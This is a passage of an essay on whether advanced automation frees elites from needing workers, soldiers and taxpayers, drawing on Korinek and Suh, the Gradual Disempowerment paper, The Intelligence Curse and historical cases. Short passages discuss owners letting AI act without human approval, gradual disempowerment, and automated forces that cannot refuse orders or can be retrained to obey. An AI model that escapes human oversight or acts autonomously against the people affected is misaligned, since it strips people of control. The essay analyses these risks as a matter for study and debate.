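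Wages may rise or fall after breakaway. In this model, more artificial labour raises workers' income if σ is below 1/α, the same condition as in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*. The number of human jobs can also shrink more slowly than the number of human tasks. If a job has five core tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks, the chance that they can do all five is 59%, so about 41% of such jobs still need a person. At 99%, only about 5% do. This assumes that employers leave jobs as they are, but they could combine the remaining human tasks from several jobs into one.

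Breakaway removes only one kind of dependence. That dependence is probably minor, because few workers could ever have threatened to stop saving, and a country whose owners save too little can borrow from abroad.

### Work that buyers want from a person

Thompson and colleagues point out that machines cannot replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. Likewise, people still mostly watch human chess players, even though computers have beaten the best of them since the late 1990s. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do all work.

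Restrepo thinks people overestimate the preference for human service. An AI therapist might be as skilled as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. Parents of a sick child would probably choose a better diagnosis over a human doctor. He is likely right about services that buyers want mainly for the result. But computing can't replace the worker when buyers specifically want a person, so his limit on wages no longer applies. If rich owners spent a fixed share of their growing income on live music and human company, pay for that work could grow with the economy.

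Such jobs, like those of the podcasters and personal chefs in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, would create little dependence on human labour. Thompson and colleagues argue that AI may not need to do all productive work for output to grow without limit, so long as it can do enough tasks.

### Physical and legal limits

Machines need energy, minerals and space, and a shortage of these could slow automation. Thompson and colleagues also argue that using AI may cost more than hiring people long after AI becomes technically able to do the work. They cite a 2024 study of visual tasks, such as checking products for faults, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

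Some of their evidence is now out of date. They illustrated a skill that needs enormous computing power with a puzzle test on which the best AI had scored 16% and people averaged 62%. By February 2026 the best AI had passed the human average. The cost of installing cameras or robots may fall more slowly, so physical work could well be the last to be automated.

Shortages of other resources would not necessarily help workers. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can worsen the outlook for wages, because it slows growth and the building of machines, so labour never becomes scarce again. Workers gain from a shortage of inputs that machines require and people don't, such as advanced chips. If the shortage is of land or energy, which people also need, the owners of machines may outbid workers for it.

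Laws could preserve the need for people more directly by requiring a human judge, doctor or driver. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, although the economy forgoes a growing share of its potential output. But an elite that needs human judges only because the law requires them could remove the requirement if it had the power to change the law.

### The owners' need for customers

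Another argument is that owners need workers to buy what they sell. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, modelled an economy in which this is true of some owners. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries. Mass production is cheap per item but has large fixed costs, mainly the pay of skilled staff, so it is worthwhile only if a firm has many customers. AI can replace the skilled staff, but they are also the middle class that buys the luxuries.

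Suppose there are 20 goods, each costing 1. Eighty unskilled workers earn 10 each and buy the first ten goods, while twenty skilled workers earn 20 each and buy all twenty. If AI makes skills worthless, everybody earns 10. Firms that make the first ten goods sell as much as before and no longer pay for skilled staff, but firms that make the other ten lose all their customers.

Luxury firms may therefore want the government to tax profits and pay everyone a basic income. If the government can't collect enough tax, these firms may prefer to restrict AI. But owners as a group gain from AI. They lose 200 in sales to skilled workers, but they save the 200 they used to pay for those workers' skills and no longer have to make the goods they sold them. Saint-Paul finds that total profits are highest with AI and no redistribution. If firms compete to influence policy by paying politicians, the result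 is AI without redistribution.

The model leaves out almost everything owners buy because it assumes they are too few to support mass production. In a highly automated economy, owners could buy from one another. The owner of robot farms could sell food to the owner of robot mines and spend the money on a private laboratory or more robots. Owners would lose the low prices of mass production, but this matters less if robots can switch easily between products.

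A supermarket chain therefore has good reason to worry about losing customers to mass unemployment, but this gives little reason to think that owners in general could not do without workers. A sudden fall in wages could still cause a severe slump while the economy adjusted, which would hurt many owners.

### Jobs without dependence

Restrepo's paper ends with the point most relevant to the lost-dependence argument. He writes that "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," but that after AGI "we would not be missed." In his formula, if half of all workers stopped, output would fall by half the labour share. With a labour share of 1%, output would fall by 0.5%, even if everybody had a job until then and earned more than people do now.

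One way to test whether elites still depend on workers is to ask what would stop if particular people walked out, and how quickly other people or machines could replace them. Employment figures cannot show this. Elites might come to depend on only a few groups of workers before they stopped depending on any. For instance, if machines could do everything except repair damaged power lines, their owners would depend completely on the repair crews and hardly at all on anyone else. The crews could demand very high pay, which would give the owners a strong reason to invest in a robot that could do the repairs.

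## What would follow if elites no longer needed workers

If a robot learned to repair power lines, the repair crews would lose their hold over the people who own the machines. The continuity argument and the lost-dependence argument disagree about what would happen next. The continuity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exploitation has existed in every economy so far.
2. Whatever has survived every earlier change in technology will survive advanced automation too.
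3. So exploitation will persist.

The lost-dependence argument is longer:

1. Elites have always needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. This need won ordinary people much of their income and political voice.
3. Advanced automation will remove the need.
4. Nothing else will protect people's income and voice in its place.
5. So both will shrink.

### What a long record of exploitation can predict

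The claim that exploitation has been universal is close to true. Some small forager bands are near-exceptions, at least among the men, but nobody has found a convincing exception among large societies. The argument's weak point is its inference from earlier technologies to advanced automation. Ploughs, looms, cotton gins and computers all left employers wanting somebody's labour, so they can't show what would happen to exploitation if employers wanted almost nobody's.

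A defender of the continuity argument could instead claim that elites use whatever advantage they have over other people for their own gain. This is more plausible, because motives probably change less than tools do, but it doesn't support the original conclusion. Highland landlords held tenants in place while kelp was profitable and paid to ship them abroad when it was not, and self-interest explains both. Anyone who thinks elites always act this way should expect most exploitation to stop when it is no longer profitable. They also have a reason to accept the most disputed premise of the lost-dependence argument, that nothing else would protect people.

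### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the lost-dependence argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and boycotting. People also steer them without trying. An economy that runs on human work pays people for it, and they spend the money on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American national output.

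If AI did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if nobody planned it. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that did not, and a state that kept human officials and soldiers would fall behind its rivals. Firms that profited from replacing people could spend some of the profit lobbying for laws that made replacing them easier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

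The elite might lose control too. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that owners who let AI systems act on their own will outcompete owners who want to approve each decision. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misses this because Cowen assumes that people will keep control of the AI systems they own. The lost-dependence argument requires only the milder possibility, in which a human elite stays in charge.

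### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology firm serves free meals because its engineers could leave. If elites no longer needed workers, the financial motive would disappear, even if people still preferred humans for some jobs. Parents might still want a human teacher, but the state would no longer profit from funding the school.

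The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 a year per person, and both had long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

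Oil made both rulers largely independent of their citizens' work, so a need for that work probably doesn't explain this gap. Eibl and Hertog point to the threat of revolt, which led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the south.

Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would protect people from an elite with advanced AI. They argue that rulers would still gain by neglecting the population, could withdraw concessions later, and could use surveillance and armed drones to stop an uprising early. The worry about withdrawn concessions seems overstated, since Oman's public services kept improving for decades after the rebellion there ended, but the worry about drones is harder to answer.

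Norway is their best example. It had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But by their own figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue, so Norway still needs taxpayers and workers. It shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not that a democracy can last when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour. *Position* errs in the other direction by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly false of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

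No oil state is a full test of the argument, because all of them still need people to run the economy and staff the police, even if many of those people are foreigners. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and also because oil runs out, which gives rulers a motive to prepare their citizens for other work.

### Warnings in 2026

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were making parts of the argument themselves. In January Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. If people lose that leverage, he wrote, democracy's implicit social contract "may stop working". In March Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is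 killing the labor-capital balance*. Both men have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, though neither obviously gains by telling voters that those products could weaken democracy.

Economists disagreed more about jobs than about politics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, who warned of a change larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Ajay Agrawal, one of the statement's organisers, said it was "not predetermined" whether AI would concentrate wealth or spread it.

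Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. He expects it to slow wage growth, because data centres absorb investment that would otherwise go to housing and factories, and employ very few people. He still thinks a shift of income from workers to owners could endanger democracy. This worry is easier to defend than the full lost-dependence argument, because rich people can buy political influence even when everyone else has a job.

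### Whether voters could act first

People whose work is losing value could still use their votes to secure an income or a share of the machines, or even to halt the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology will advance without interruption.

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall predicts a serious voter backlash in the United States once unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, though he admits that this threshold is a guess. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise could decide a close election. In May 2026, Hall observed that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans cared about most, but it became a prominent issue in that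 November's congressional elections.

Voters would have specific policies to demand. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and a four-day week in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes Altman's earlier idea that large companies would give such a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of these companies after 10 years and more than half after 28. The richest tenth of Americans now own 93% of all shares.

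Hall doubts that companies can hand down such a settlement. He argues that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal came out of pressure from strikers and populist movements, and he compares the companies' plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. This is an objection to the companies writing the plan. It also suggests that voters could get more than the companies are offering, if they still have the power to bargain.

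Timing is therefore the main difficulty. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for years before they collapse, so most voters might see no reason to demand ownership while they were in the best position to get it. Amodei warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", but this should persuade them only while the public has the power to impose one.

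### Whether laws and habits would last

Rights and payments can outlast the conditions that produced them. Governments already support pensioners and disabled people without expecting them to work, though workers' taxes and votes help sustain that support.

Japan's samurai are a useful test because they kept their income long after losing their military function. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions them as a class that lost its standing once conscripted peasants had modern rifles, but by then Japan had been almost entirely at peace for more than two centuries, and samurai families had drawn hereditary stipends throughout. Many earned them as officials rather than soldiers. A new government began conscripting commoners in 1873. Three years later it replaced the stipends, which had taken up about a third of its spending, with bonds that left many families much poorer.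 Samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

Habit and law protected the samurai for generations after Japan stopped fighting wars. That protection ended within a few years once the government had other soldiers, wanted the money it spent on the samurai, and could defeat those who resisted. A highly automated state might likewise be able to replace its workers and defeat any resistance, but it would be short of money only if supporting people were expensive.

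### Whether support would become cheap

Suppose a country produces 100 and spends 20 on people without work. If output grows tenfold and supporting them at the same standard of living still costs 20, that spending falls from 20% of output to 2%. Even a selfish elite might pay that much to avoid unrest, and a few generous billionaires might cover it alone.

Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. Recipients don't vote in the countries that give it, and those countries have little need of their work. The main donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in 2024, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%, although they could easily have afforded more. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of its aid programmes within a few months. Still, small sums can do a lot of good. Amodei points out that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, an American programme against HIV, have saved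 tens of millions of lives.

Supporting people might also cost more if they competed with machines for land and energy. If support were cheap, an elite could probably afford to keep everyone alive, but someone would still have to choose to do so.

### Rival elites and rival states

Elites rarely act together, and a losing faction may look for allies among ordinary people. Disraeli, for example, may have hoped to gain voters by extending the franchise in 1867. But allies usually need something to offer, such as a town's permission to build a data centre. Voters can decide which faction governs as long as the factions respect elections, but people who can't vote, fight or withhold useful work have much less to offer.

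Competition between states could also work against ordinary people. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that scarce bronze weapons once gave power to small elites in chariots, and that power later spread when cheaper iron made it possible to equip whole armies of commoners. If new technology gave an advantage to states that relied less on their people, competition might push even a well-meaning government to spend less on them.

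How much competition between countries limits support for people without work depends on what the government is trying to provide. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year and reinvest whatever they don't spend on people without work, and each unit reinvested in machines adds 0.2 units to the next year's output. The first country spends nothing on these people. If the second always spends a quarter of its output on them, the first country's economy is 2.3 times as large after 20 years, and the gap keeps widening. If the second spends a fixed 25 units a year instead, the first country's economy never gets more than a third larger. Under these assumptions, competition makes it much harder to give people an equal share of growth than to give them a decent living.

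### Whether dependence ever protected people

A more basic objection is that elites often treated the people they needed appallingly. Caribbean planters depended on enslaved workers and worked many of them to death. Russia's rulers needed peasants for centuries without giving them a vote. If being needed helped these people so little, workers may lose little when elites no longer need them.

Workers might even gain if elites no longer needed them, because that need also gave elites a reason to coerce them. Planters in the American South opposed federal welfare while they needed people to pick cotton, and seem to have opposed it less strongly once they had machines. An elite that needed no workers would have no economic reason to stop people from moving, studying or living on public money.

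Defenders of the lost-dependence argument can accept all of this history. They need only show that ordinary people could not have won their gains from an elite that could replace them. On this view, being needed gave workers bargaining power, but most people in the past were too weak or scattered to use it. The objection does weaken any simple forecast that people will be treated worse as their work loses value. Mississippi's black families gained the vote just as planters stopped needing them, though they had help from outsiders whose power did not depend on cotton.

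### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

Revolt explains the timing of past reforms better than the everyday need for labour does, and a revolt can succeed even if the rebels are unemployed. This suggests that people replaced by machines could still force reforms, though rebels have rarely beaten an army that was willing to keep shooting at them.

In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had fired on crowds one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within days. Refusal does not always work. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors jailed him and found other commanders. But a ruler who gives such an order still needs officers to carry it out, and can't be sure how many will refuse.

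According to Kulveit and colleagues, human soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders and have families among the people they might have to attack. Automated forces would have no families, and they couldn't refuse orders unless somebody built in that ability. Amodei similarly argues that autocracies need people to carry out their orders. He worries that a handful of people with their "fingers on the button" could run an army of drones without anybody else's cooperation.

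Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and such systems might be harder to bribe or frighten than conscripts. But anyone able to retrain them could make them obey such orders. Much would depend on whether courts, legislatures or several rival bodies had to approve any retraining.

Automating police and armies may therefore matter more to people's political voice than automating offices. An elite that needed no workers but still relied on human soldiers would have to keep those soldiers loyal, and its position would resemble that of today's oil monarchies. If it needed neither workers nor soldiers, it would be in a position no ruler has ever held, and past revolts would be a poor guide to what its subjects could achieve.

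### Proposed remedies

The most popular remedy is to tax machines and pay everybody an income. *Position* argues that governments must pass such a tax early, before they lose their reason to. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would not solve the problem, because citizens who once paid for the state would live on its payments, giving the state leverage over them. An income may not prevent political unrest either. Jacobs notes that welfare payments have so far failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties.

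Giving people shares in their own names might make them less dependent on each year's budget. *Resolving the automation paradox* also treats ownership as crucial, and warns that democracy could be in danger if workers own little of the capital that replaces them. But poor people may sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them for very little, and a small group of buyers came to control much of the country's industry. A fund that nobody can sell avoids this problem, but politicians control it.

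Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible by favouring AI tools that a person directs over agents that replace the person. This would give voters more time and let more businesses build up skills and assets of their own. They argued in 2025 that people working with AI would stay ahead for at least a few years. They cited a trend which implied that AI would not reliably complete month-long software tasks for almost seven years. By late 2026, however, AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Firms also have little reason to choose a tool over an agent once the agent is cheaper.

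They also want to prevent AI disasters by technical means, such as better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. They fear that a disaster would persuade the public to put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then need nobody else.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by recording AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. They would also require human oversight of important decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that this would help if the overseers could not understand the decisions and knew they would lose their jobs for arguing. Kulveit and colleagues concede that people have an incentive to get around rules that reduce profit, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing disempowerment.

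### Exclusion instead of exploitation

If the lost-dependence argument is right and the remedies fail, most people would suffer what Wright called nonexploitative economic oppression, because the owners would shut them out without using their work.

In an extreme version, which Carvalho presents as an unlikely but catastrophic risk, elites retreat into "isolated palace households" and may come to see no reason for the masses to exist. He also expects AI companies to gain a power that workers have lost, since a company could bring a country to a standstill by withholding its services, much as a general strike does.

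Owners with no reason to keep other people alive would not necessarily have a reason to kill them. As with Wright's settlers and the Highland landlords, the main danger would come from owners who wanted what other people relied on, such as farmland, water or electricity. If these were plentiful, owners would lose very little by leaving people alone.

Exclusion would also change people's grounds for claiming a share of what the economy produces. Weavers can argue that they made the cloth. People who had never worked in an automated economy would need another argument, perhaps that nobody made the land and minerals, or that AI companies trained their systems on what millions of people had written. These arguments may be just as good, but people without jobs could not strike in support of them.

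Some people might live comfortably and still have no say in how they are treated. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time. A citizen who received a generous income from an elite that could safely cancel it would be in a similar position, even though they were neither exploited nor poor.

### How exploitation could continue

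Exploitation would probably continue during the transition and might get worse for some workers. People who fear that a machine will replace them may accept lower pay and harder conditions to keep their jobs. Building AI has also involved badly paid work. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for one of OpenAI's contractors took home less than $2 an hour. Traffickers would also keep using forced labour wherever a captive cost less than a robot, and machines may never fully replace the victims of commercial sexual exploitation.

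Personal service could outlast the transition. Suppose a rich household would pay up to 100 for a human butler, and there are so many applicants that the butler gets only the lowest wage they would accept plus a tenth of the gap between that wage and 100. Someone with almost nothing, who would take the job for 5, earns 14.5. If a basic income means that nobody will take the job for less than 40, the butler earns 46. An income that lets people refuse work would protect them from exploitation as well as hunger. Without one, rich people who enjoyed giving orders could find plenty of servants, although a small elite could employ only a small part of the population.

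Exploitation could also continue by definition, since under Roemer's original test the robots' owners count as exploiters even of people who never work. Someone could defend the continuity argument this way, but calling these people exploited would not make them less excluded or give them more to withhold.

The workers in an automated economy might be AI systems, and if those systems have interests of their own, their owners could be exploiting them. Wright's conditions could cover AI systems only if they can be made worse off, which is an open question. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, suggests that owners might rationally pay AI systems "salaries" by letting them use some of a company's assets for their own goals. Owners would do this to get better work, which is also why slaveholders sometimes let skilled slaves keep part of their earnings. But an owner could also train an AI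 system to want only to work, and its consent would then be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.
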